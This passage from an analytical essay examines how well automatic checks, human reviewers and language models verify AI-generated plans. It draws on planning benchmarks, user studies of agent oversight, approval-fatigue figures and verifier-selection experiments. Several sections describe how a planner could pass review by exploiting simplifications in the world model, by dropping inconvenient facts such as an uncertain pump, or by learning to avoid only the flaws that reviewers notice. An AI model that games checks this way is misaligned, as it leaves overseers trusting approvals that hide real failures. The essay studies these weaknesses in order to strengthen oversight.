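This argument shows only that the verifier can't prove the part about complexity, which leaves open whether it can prove compliance. If a policy requires only that the output start with a zero, about half of all cases comply, including extremely complex ones, and a verifier can certify each of them by looking at one digit. Hasan's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

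Some policies have compliant cases that no fixed verifier can certify, as with undecidable questions about arbitrary programs. But a verifier can always check a loop-free conformant plan in a finite model, given enough time and memory.

Hasan recommends that each case include its own proof. This is good advice when checking a proof takes less work than finding one, but it can't overcome the kind of limit Hasan describes. Hasan defines a verifier as a checker of proofs in a fixed system, so if such a verifier can't certify a case, there is no proof in that system to include.

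### How much is lost in practice

On standard test problems, planners have lost little by using the 0-approximation. Son, Tu and colleagues tested two such planners on problems about bombs, packages, windows, dirty rooms and dominoes. In the domino problem, the plan is to swing a ball into the first of a row of dominoes, each knocking over the next. One of the two planners solved it for 5,000 dominoes in 36 seconds, while a planner that reasons exactly ran out of time at 500.

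Son and colleagues describe incompleteness as a reasonable sacrifice for efficiency and write that their planners could solve all the established benchmarks they used. But their results include two large delivery problems that neither planner solved within half an hour. They attribute these failures to the rule that guided the search.

Son and Tu's experiments support this explanation. They ran the same planner with exact reasoning and with the 0-approximation, splitting on facts where necessary. In the delivery problems, every possible start was a complete list of facts, so the two versions reasoned identically. On one of these problems, both found a plan with 350 steps while another planner found one with only 34, so the approximation can't be the reason for the longer plan.

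On most of the other problems, it saved a great deal of time:

| Problem | Unknown facts | Exact reasoning | 0-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, 10 packages | 10 | 1.04 seconds | 0.007 seconds |
| Bomb, 20 packages | 20 | Over 30 minutes | 0.036 seconds |
| Bomb, 100 packages | 100 | Over 30 minutes | 2.3 seconds |
| Locking windows in 5 rooms | 10 | 5.5 seconds | 0.018 seconds |
| Cleaning 500 objects in 5 rooms | 500 | Over 30 minutes | 68 seconds |

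These times are for finding a plan, which includes checking many partial plans. For most of the benchmarks, Son and Tu's method selected no facts to split on, so the simple check was already complete.

But the check can also fail on very small problems. In another of Son and Tu's examples, one package may contain a bomb and a toilet may be clogged. The plan "flush, dunk" always works, but an earlier version of their planner returned no plan because it used the rule that dunking disarms the bomb if the bomb is armed. Since it is unknown whether the bomb is armed, the checker can't record the effect, and it doesn't account for the fact that an unarmed bomb stays unarmed.

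*Some Results on the Completeness of Approximation Based Reasoning* (Son, Pontelli and To, 2008) drops the condition from the rule, leaving only that the bomb is not armed after dunking. Both rules describe the same world, but the check accepts the plan only under the second. The larger bomb problems in the table must use the second rule, since under the first, Son and Tu's method would have split on every package, giving 2^100 cases for 100 packages.

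Eiter and colleagues' knowledge-based description of the bomb problem has a similar effect. With ten packages and one bomb, the usual description has ten possible starts. If each dunking may or may not clog the toilet, a plan that dunks every package can unfold in 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 ways. The knowledge-based description has one start, in which no package is known to be harmless. Dunking a package makes it known to be harmless and makes the state of the toilet unknown. The next dunking is possible only if the toilet is known to be clear, so the plan has to include a flush between dunkings.

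Every action now has one result, so an ordinary planner can find a plan that alternates "dunk" and "flush", which takes 19 steps for ten packages. Planning was often several orders of magnitude faster.

The new description omits that there is exactly one bomb. This does no harm here, because the planner has to dunk every package anyway. If the planner also had a jammer that could block one detonator, using it would be a valid plan, but only because there is no second bomb. A checker using the new description would reject that plan.

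This suggests that the loss depends as much on how people write the model as on the plans. Planning researchers chose how to write the benchmarks, so the results show that useful plans can be easy to check, but they don't show what share of a highly capable system's plans would be easy to check.

### Whether the loss is acceptable

One objection is that this policy may reject the best plans. Suppose a planner submits 80 valid and 20 invalid plans, and the check passes 60 of the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. If each valid plan is worth 1 unit and each invalid one does h units of harm, the policy yields 60 units and approving everything yields 80 − 20h, so the policy is better if h is greater than 1. If the 20 rejected valid plans are worth 10 units each, approving everything yields 260 − 20h, and the policy is better only if h is greater than 10.

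The policy therefore suits decisions where an invalid plan could do far more harm than a valid one could do good. It is less suitable when waiting is also dangerous, for example when a river is rising and no plan for opening the floodgate passes the check. The loss is smaller if the planner can replace a rejected plan with one that passes. In the example with A and B, the replacement might be a third action that costs more but reaches the goal whatever x is.

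Replacement is least likely for the plans that Yudkowsky considers most important, because they depend on facts that people don't know. Reviewers with no reliable model of those facts would have to reject such plans, which would avoid the risks but also give up the benefits.

Competitors may also refuse to give up the valid plans that the policy rejects. With h = 5 and each valid plan worth 1 unit, approving everything loses society 20 units, while the policy gains it 60. But a company that bears only a tenth of the harm gains 80 − 10 = 70 units by approving everything, which is more than a company gains by following the policy. This is a reason to apply the policy to everyone, or to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

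The policy also gives the planner a reason to exploit simplifications in the model. A planner that can't get an invalid plan past the check may still look for a plan that is valid in the model but fails in reality. This can happen without dishonesty, since a search for plans that pass will also find some that pass because the model leaves something out.

The danger is greater if the planner can change the model. Suppose a reviewer rejects a plan because nobody knows whether a pump works. The planner could resubmit the plan with a model that omits the pump and in which the water level always falls, and the plan would pass. Eiter and colleagues' approach allows a modeller to leave facts open or drop them only if they are irrelevant to the problem, so someone has to judge whether they are irrelevant.

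People can reduce this danger by fixing the model before the planner starts, but banning later changes would also exclude harmless ones, such as the shorter rule for dunking. The reviewer can confirm that the two versions of that rule agree by comparing their results with the bomb armed and with it unarmed. The reviewer can't test the removal of the pump from the model this way, because whether it matters depends on the real pump and river.

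## How well people and language models review plans

Someone has to judge whether the planner may leave the pump out of the model. A person or a language model also has to review plans written only in ordinary language, because a planning program can't check them. Several recent studies measure how well people and language models do this work. Most are small, but they give a rough idea of how many errors reviewers miss and how reliable their approval is.

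### People checking an agent's results

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface that shows people what an AI agent is doing in a web browser. The 12 participants in each study worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could edit its plan before it started, take over the browser, and refuse actions that couldn't be undone. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts got it wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

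The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a "specification" that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Format | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
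| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and the flowchart shows little except steps. People reviewing plans may make the same mistake, because a plan consists mainly of steps.

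For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into a new interface and compared it with the original one. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, four with each interface, and half of the results were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong results with either interface, so the improvement came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to zero.

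Participants who correctly recognised a wrong result took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. But participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The new interface puts a green tick next to each requirement that the agent reports as met, which may have reassured people even when the report was wrong.

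With only 24 wrong results per interface, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The participants knew some results might be wrong, had about five minutes for each, and could search the web themselves. Several said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life.

### Developers approving plans

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied plans that people approve before an agent starts work. They first interviewed 10 software practitioners. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Accepting a plan without fully understanding it is sensible as long as mistakes are reversible. Christiano's standard of a meaningful chance of catching fraud had the same condition.

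Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a review tool that displays a plan's assumptions, highlights important decisions and attaches tests to each phase. Sixteen developers each reviewed two plans for new features in a bookmark manager they had never worked on. They used Waypoint for one plan and a coding agent's built-in plan mode for the other. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

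| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests, questions and other comments | 54 | 83 |
| About tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| About what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| About the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Waypoint led developers to ask for more of the things that make a plan checkable. The last row also reflects what happened after approval, because Waypoint instructs the agent to run the tests and record the evidence. Even with Waypoint, some developers approved a plan without commenting on it.

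On a short quiz about the code and the plan, developers scored about the same with both tools. But they were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.9 versus 3.4 on a five-point scale). As in the third Magentic-UI study, a better display increased people's confidence without measurably improving what they knew.

The experiment can't show how often developers approve invalid plans. Agents worked from all 32 approved plans, and every result passed the tests for the requested features, as did 16 results that agents produced without a plan. But the tests missed some failures. One agent stopped after changing the server software and left out the web and mobile changes in its approved plan.

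Earlier studies give some reason for caution. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. They also cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which poor plans led to worse results than no plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and co-authors in which involving users in planning didn't help them trust the agent appropriately.

### Approval rates in everyday use

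Engineers approved 82% of the coding plans that an agent called HULA generated for them at work, according to Felder and colleagues. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of plans, according to the developer site Hyrax. But they approve 97% of permission requests, such as requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve permission requests by reflex. The rates alone don't support this, because they also depend on how many of the plans and requests were bad. If 3% of requests were dangerous and users refused exactly those, a 97% approval rate would be perfect. Users may also reject a sound plan because it made them realise they wanted something else.

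Tests with commands known to be dangerous are more informative. Hyrax describes one in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its success rate didn't fall over time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". Anthropic used such figures to justify letting the classifier replace most approval requests, which also makes its product more convenient. But the comparison is hard to dismiss, and the programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests don't lead to safe behaviour. He also notes that the classifier still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

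The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy.

These figures suggest that asking a person to approve a plan one small step at a time can make review worse. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" fifty times may read the fifty-first step less carefully than they would have read the whole plan at once.

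### Language models as validators

Language models could take over some of this work, but a model that can produce plans can't necessarily check them. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests several planning skills separately, with 130 questions for each. To test validation, the researchers took a valid plan, replaced one action with an action that is impossible at that point, and asked for the position of the first impossible action. To test planning, they asked for a next action that brings the goal one step closer. Someone who could always answer the planning question correctly could build a shortest plan one action at a time.

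| Model | Finding the impossible action | Choosing the next action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 55% |
| o1-mini | 78% | 64% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53% | 36% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 70% | 78% |

All five models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the lack of a consistent pattern is still interesting. A simple program can find the impossible action almost instantly, while choosing the best next action is PSPACE-hard in general. Two of the five models still did better on the harder task, so what is easy for a conventional program isn't necessarily easy for a language model.

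o1-preview's low score may largely reflect poor counting. When its answer was wrong, it was off by one position in 86% of cases, so it came within one step of the flaw in about 90% of all questions.

The test also doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a valid plan, because every plan in it contains an impossible action. A model that finds a flaw in every plan could score well and still be useless to a reviewer.

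Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Their statistical analysis suggests that the questions draw on two separate abilities. The first, following the rules for individual actions, is what validation mainly requires, and it improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, working out what can ever happen and what must happen on the way to the goal, barely improved, even when the models could keep notes on the states they had explored.

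This second ability may matter more when outcomes are uncertain, because a critic has to work out which sequences of events could make the plan fail. The study doesn't test this directly.

The models also seemed to contain information that they didn't use when judging answers. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgments of the same answers were right 50% of the time.

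Models trained specifically to check plans can do it well on some problems. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes small models that learned to label plans as correct or incorrect. In several types of problem, they stayed accurate on plans longer than those in their training data, but in a less restricted version of one problem, their accuracy fell as the plans got longer or involved more objects.

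Recent scores for producing plans vary widely. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where agents must find their way through a large collection of software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of tasks correctly, but most other models completed less than 60%. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that four models failed on most problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions, usually because they ignored an action's preconditions. The most expensive prompting methods cost 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. The paper advises developers to add a validator that blocks impossible actions.

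The validation tests all use fully known worlds. The user studies involve more uncertainty, such as a price the agent can't find or a network restriction nobody mentioned, but they don't specify the possible states or their probabilities. None of these tests or studies measures how well a reviewer can tell whether a plan works from every starting state or meets a success threshold θ. The complexity results are about these two tasks, which people and language models probably find harder than checking one known course of events.

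### When most submitted plans are invalid

The value of an approval also depends on how many of the submitted plans are valid. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of valid plans and 5% of invalid ones. If 500 of 1,000 plans are valid, the reviewer approves 475 valid plans and 25 invalid ones, so 95% of the approved plans are valid. If only 10 are valid, the reviewer approves about 9.5 valid plans and 49.5 invalid ones, so only 16% of the approved plans are valid.

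This is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of valid plans for each invalid one:

odds after approval = odds before review × (share of valid plans passed ÷ share of invalid plans passed)

In the example, the reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by 95/5 = 19, so odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. With the original Magentic-UI interface, participants accepted 22 of 24 right results and 11 of 24 wrong ones, so their approval only doubled the odds that a result was right. The table compares these participants with three reviewers who pass 95% of valid plans and different shares of invalid ones. The last four columns give the share of approved plans that are valid.

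| Valid before review | Magentic-UI participants | 5% of invalid plans passed | 1% passed | 0.1% passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 18% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The difference in difficulty between finding and checking plans can therefore make a reviewer's approvals less reliable. If a planner can search for plans but can't check them, it has to submit its most promising candidates. The harder it is to find a valid plan, the smaller the share of valid candidates is likely to be. If one candidate in a million is valid, a reviewer who passes only 0.1% of invalid plans approves at least about 1,000 invalid plans for each valid one.

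This doesn't happen if an honest planner can check its own plans and discard the invalid ones before the reviewer sees them. It also doesn't happen if the reviewer uses a sound but incomplete check, which passes no invalid plans. The danger is greatest when the planner is guessing and the reviewer relies on judgement.

Reviewers usually don't know what share of the plans is valid, but the number they have already rejected is evidence about it. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with 50% of submitted plans valid, and half are hard, with 1% valid. If the reviewer who passes 5% of invalid plans approves the first plan for a problem, the problem is probably easy, and the plan has an 87% chance of being valid. If the same reviewer rejects 19 plans and approves the twentieth, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the approved plan has only a 16% chance of being valid. *Mining or Synthesis?*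 (2026) describes this effect in mathematics problems, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong the more attempts the model needed.

### Choosing one plan from many

A reviewer might hope to solve the problem by asking for more plans. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for what happens when a verifier judges N independent candidates and someone picks one of the approved candidates at random. If a is the chance that a candidate is both valid and approved, and s is the chance that it is approved, the chance of ending up with a valid one is:

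(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier approves at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the share of approved candidates that are valid, and it doesn't depend on N. For the reviewer who passes 95% of valid and 5% of invalid plans, when 1% of plans are valid, a is 0.0095 and s is 0.059:

| Number of plans | At least one plan is valid | The chosen plan is valid |
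|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 16% |

With 1,000 plans, there is almost certainly a valid one among them, but the reviewer will probably choose another.

A small experiment shows how quickly accuracy falls as a verifier makes more errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a language model answer each of 512 school mathematics problems 32 times and used a verifier to choose one answer per problem. With a perfect verifier, the chosen answer was right 77% of the time. This fell to 53% when 10% of the verdicts were wrong, 29% when 30% were wrong, and 21% when 50% were wrong, at which point the verifier is no better than a coin toss.

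Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote can make approval less reliable than a single judge's. Suppose each judge independently passes any valid plan with probability 95%. One in ten invalid plans looks so convincing that each judge independently passes it with probability 80%, and the judges reject all other invalid plans. Approval by a single judge then multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by 95/8, or 11.9. A majority of three judges passes 99.3% of valid plans and 9.0% of invalid ones, which lowers the factor to 11.1. Requiring all three to approve raises it to 16.7 but rejects about 14% of valid plans.

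Other reviewers score each candidate and choose the highest. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, simulated this with short computer programs as the candidates. The verifiers estimated from a program's features how well it would work, and running the program gave its true quality. Reddy and Karmakar then compared the quality of the program each verifier scored highest with that of the best candidate.

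With few candidates, both a weak and a stronger verifier achieved 94% of the perfect result. With 4,096 candidates, the weak one achieved 32% and the stronger one 59%. As the number of candidates grew, the stronger verifier's choices kept improving, but the weak one's levelled off. In a simpler version of the experiment, the weak verifier's choices eventually got worse, because the search increasingly found programs that it scored too highly.

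They found that the effect was milder with AI judges that read real code without running it. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, a weaker judge's result fell from 84% to 73% of the perfect result. A stronger judge's fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. Choosing from a few dozen candidates may therefore do little harm if the reviewer is good relative to the task's difficulty, but a highly capable planner could search through far more candidates than that.

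### Errors that reviewers tend to miss

Even an honest planner can produce plans that mislead a reviewer. For each problem, Reddy and Karmakar picked out of 32 ordinary programs the one that the weaker judge overrated most. On average, the judge scored it 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure overstates the danger, because the judge wouldn't always choose the most overrated program. Still, some honest attempts are very misleading by accident, and a search for high scores is likely to find them.

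*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training AI systems that do alignment research. If people reward a system for work that looks right to them, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss.

Suppose 100 plans have one flaw each, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. The reviewer catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the subtle ones.

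| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an obvious flaw | 80 | 8 |
| Plans with a subtle flaw | 20 | 18 |
| Flawed plans that the reviewer catches | 74% | 35% |
| Flawed plans that the reviewer approves | 26 | 17 |

The plans have improved, and the reviewer approves fewer flawed ones. But anyone who relies on the old detection rate of 74% will trust an approval far too much. For the same reason, a critic's lack of objections becomes weaker evidence that a plan is sound.

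Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no human colleague would make. In one of their examples, a system names a test file in a way that reveals to the model being tested that the test is for hidden bad behaviour. A reviewer who has learned from human mistakes may not think to look for this. AI systems with the same training may also share blind spots, and some AI arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

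This is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, about work "without clear evaluation criteria". It applies to judging whether a model leaves out something important, but not to soundly checking a plan within a given model.

In many fields, people find the mistakes that reviewers missed once they start using the work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for alignment, because an AI system that people wrongly consider safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices the mistake. A plan with irreversible consequences could also do lasting harm before anyone notices a mistake in it.

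### Learning from outcomes and combining reviewers

When people can safely try some plans, the results can make a reviewer more reliable. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small model to predict the true quality of code from an AI judge's score and features of the code. They updated the model with the results of running the code it had rated highly. This reduced the average error from 0.35 to 0.15. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes increased the error to 0.40.

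More accurate scores don't always lead to better choices, though. If a correction lowers every high score by the same rule, the same candidate still comes first. In the experiment with AI judges, correcting the scores didn't improve the choice of programs, mainly because the chosen programs were already nearly perfect.

Reviewers can also work in stages. If 1% of plans are valid and an automatic screen multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by 19, 16% of the plans that reach a person are valid. If that person doubles the odds, as the Magentic-UI participants did, 28% of the approved plans are valid. A second automatic screen as good as the first, in place of the person, would raise the share to 78%. Both calculations treat the second reviewer's mistakes as independent of the first's.

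In these examples, a person who reads every plan adds less than a good second screen. People may add more when they have information that the screen lacks, such as that the pump broke down last winter. In one case from Felder and colleagues' interviews, a plan depended on a network connection that another team's documentation ruled out, and the agent had overlooked the rule. Checking the plan's steps more carefully wouldn't have exposed the problem, but someone who knew the rule could have found it by checking the plan's assumptions.
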